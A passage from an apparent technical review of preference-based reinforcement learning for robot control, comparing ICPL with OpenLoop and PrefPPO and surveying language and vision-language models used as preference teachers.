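ICPL and OpenLoop use the same language model and the same number of programs, so the difference between their results shows what the choices contribute. The table also includes results with human volunteers, for which the team used the newer GPT-4o.

| Task | OpenLoop (no feedback) | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
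| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Simulated choices helped most on Ant and ShadowHand, where the best score also tended to rise over the five rounds. With human choices, the gains on Humanoid and AllegroHand were only about 1 per cent. Yu and colleagues report that human choices improved on OpenLoop by an average of 18.4 per cent, but much of that comes from Quadcopter, where halving an already tiny distance counts as a 55 per cent improvement. Without Quadcopter, the average is about 9 per cent.

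The human results are slightly disadvantaged because OpenLoop's score is that of its best policy according to the hidden measure, while the volunteers had to choose by eye. In one Humanoid experiment, a volunteer correctly discarded two robots that mostly spun round, then mistakenly picked one that scored 4.5 over one that scored 5.9 because the two were running in slightly different directions. The chosen policy's score still reached 7.0 by the fifth round. The change of language model could favour the human results, since GPT-4o may write better programs than GPT-4 did for OpenLoop.

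It is less clear that the person needs to pick the worst video. In one ablation, the team removed the worst program from a prompt that already lacked the training history. Scores rose on four of the seven harder tasks and fell on three. If the worst video adds nothing, 20 of the 49 comparisons are unnecessary.

The strongest evidence for using human choices comes from a task without a reward function, in which Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real person. GPT-4o's programs most often produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the only requirement is leaving the ground. In the first round, a volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never got off the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. In the 2026 version, 20 other volunteers judged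 the results, and a clear majority preferred ICPL's to OpenLoop's.

The human trials did not include PrefPPO, so the evidence for the thirtyfold saving in queries comes entirely from simulated answers. Human time would also be a better measure than the number of queries. At four seconds each, 1,500 comparisons of short clips take 100 minutes. An ICPL volunteer watches 30 longer videos, which probably takes much less time in total, but each experiment with people lasted two to three days because new policies had to train between rounds.

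ICPL also depends on videos that show what people need to judge. The team left ANYmal out of the human trials because nobody could tell from a video whether the robot was following its speed commands. PrefPPO would have the same problem with human teachers.

### Language models as teachers

A language model can also answer the queries, with the rest of PrefPPO or PEBBLE unchanged. In *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), several language models each write a program that scores a whole segment. Unlike the usual simulated teacher, these programs can measure qualities such as smoothness that depend on many steps together. The reward model still sums separate scores for each step, so it can only approximate such measurements.

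PrefCLM combines the scores with Dempster-Shafer theory, which pools evidence and lets each evaluator leave part of its belief undecided. Suppose one program gives two segments 8 and 2 points and another gives them 4.5 and 5.5. A majority vote would be tied. Under PrefCLM's rule, if an evaluator may leave at most half its belief undecided, the first program assigns a belief of 0.64 to the first segment and 0.16 to the second, while the second program assigns 0.25 and 0.30. Combining these and removing the conflicting part gives a belief of about 0.65 for the first segment and 0.24 for the second. The first program outweighs the second because it is more confident, which is sensible if confidence reflects accuracy, but a confident evaluator can still be wrong.

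Wang and colleagues report that these teachers matched or beat carefully written simulated ones on standard tasks. Ten people in a study could also describe in words what they wanted, and the language models revised their scoring programs to match. *PREDILECT* (2024) similarly combines people's preferences with written prompts, in which people can explain why they chose a clip.

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can compare clips without a scoring program. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses one to label pairs and limits how many labels people add. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) has Gemini compare segments from a fixed dataset, then trains the policy directly on those comparisons. On Meta-world arm tasks, this worked better than earlier methods that use vision-language models to produce rewards.

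These teachers are cheap but make mistakes, so the training loss matters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) discusses replacing cross-entropy with the mean absolute error between the label and the predicted probability. When a label contradicts an 8-point lead in predicted reward, the slope of the absolute error is only about 0.0003, so the label has almost no effect. The drawback is that the reward model's own confident mistakes are hard to correct, as they are under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10 per cent of answers are random.

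When a program answers the queries, there is also less reason to ask about only two clips. Katkuri and Kawada (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, have a vision-language model rank a list and fit the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. For three clips with predicted totals $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, the probability of ranking them in that order is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}} \times \frac{e^{R_2}}{e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}}$$

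With two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A complete ranking of six clips orders all 15 pairs, while choosing the best and worst clips, as in ICPL, orders nine. Katkuri and Kawada describe the results from rankings as competitive with those from pairwise labels, so the extra information per request doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy.

A language model may be more useful as a reward writer for some tasks and as a teacher for others. *MAPL* (2026) compares the two approaches on robot locomotion with GPT-5-mini. On every terrain, reward models trained on 500 trajectory pairs led to better final speed tracking than rewards written by the language model, over five runs per method. They also matched, and sometimes beat, PPO with expert-tuned rewards. The written rewards produced faster progress at some points early in training.

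ICPL appears to be the only one of these methods tested against PrefPPO. A closer comparison would keep PrefPPO's short segments and learning algorithm and change only the source of the labels. PrefCLM's labels have the same format as a person's, so they could replace human labels without changes to the reward model or PPO.
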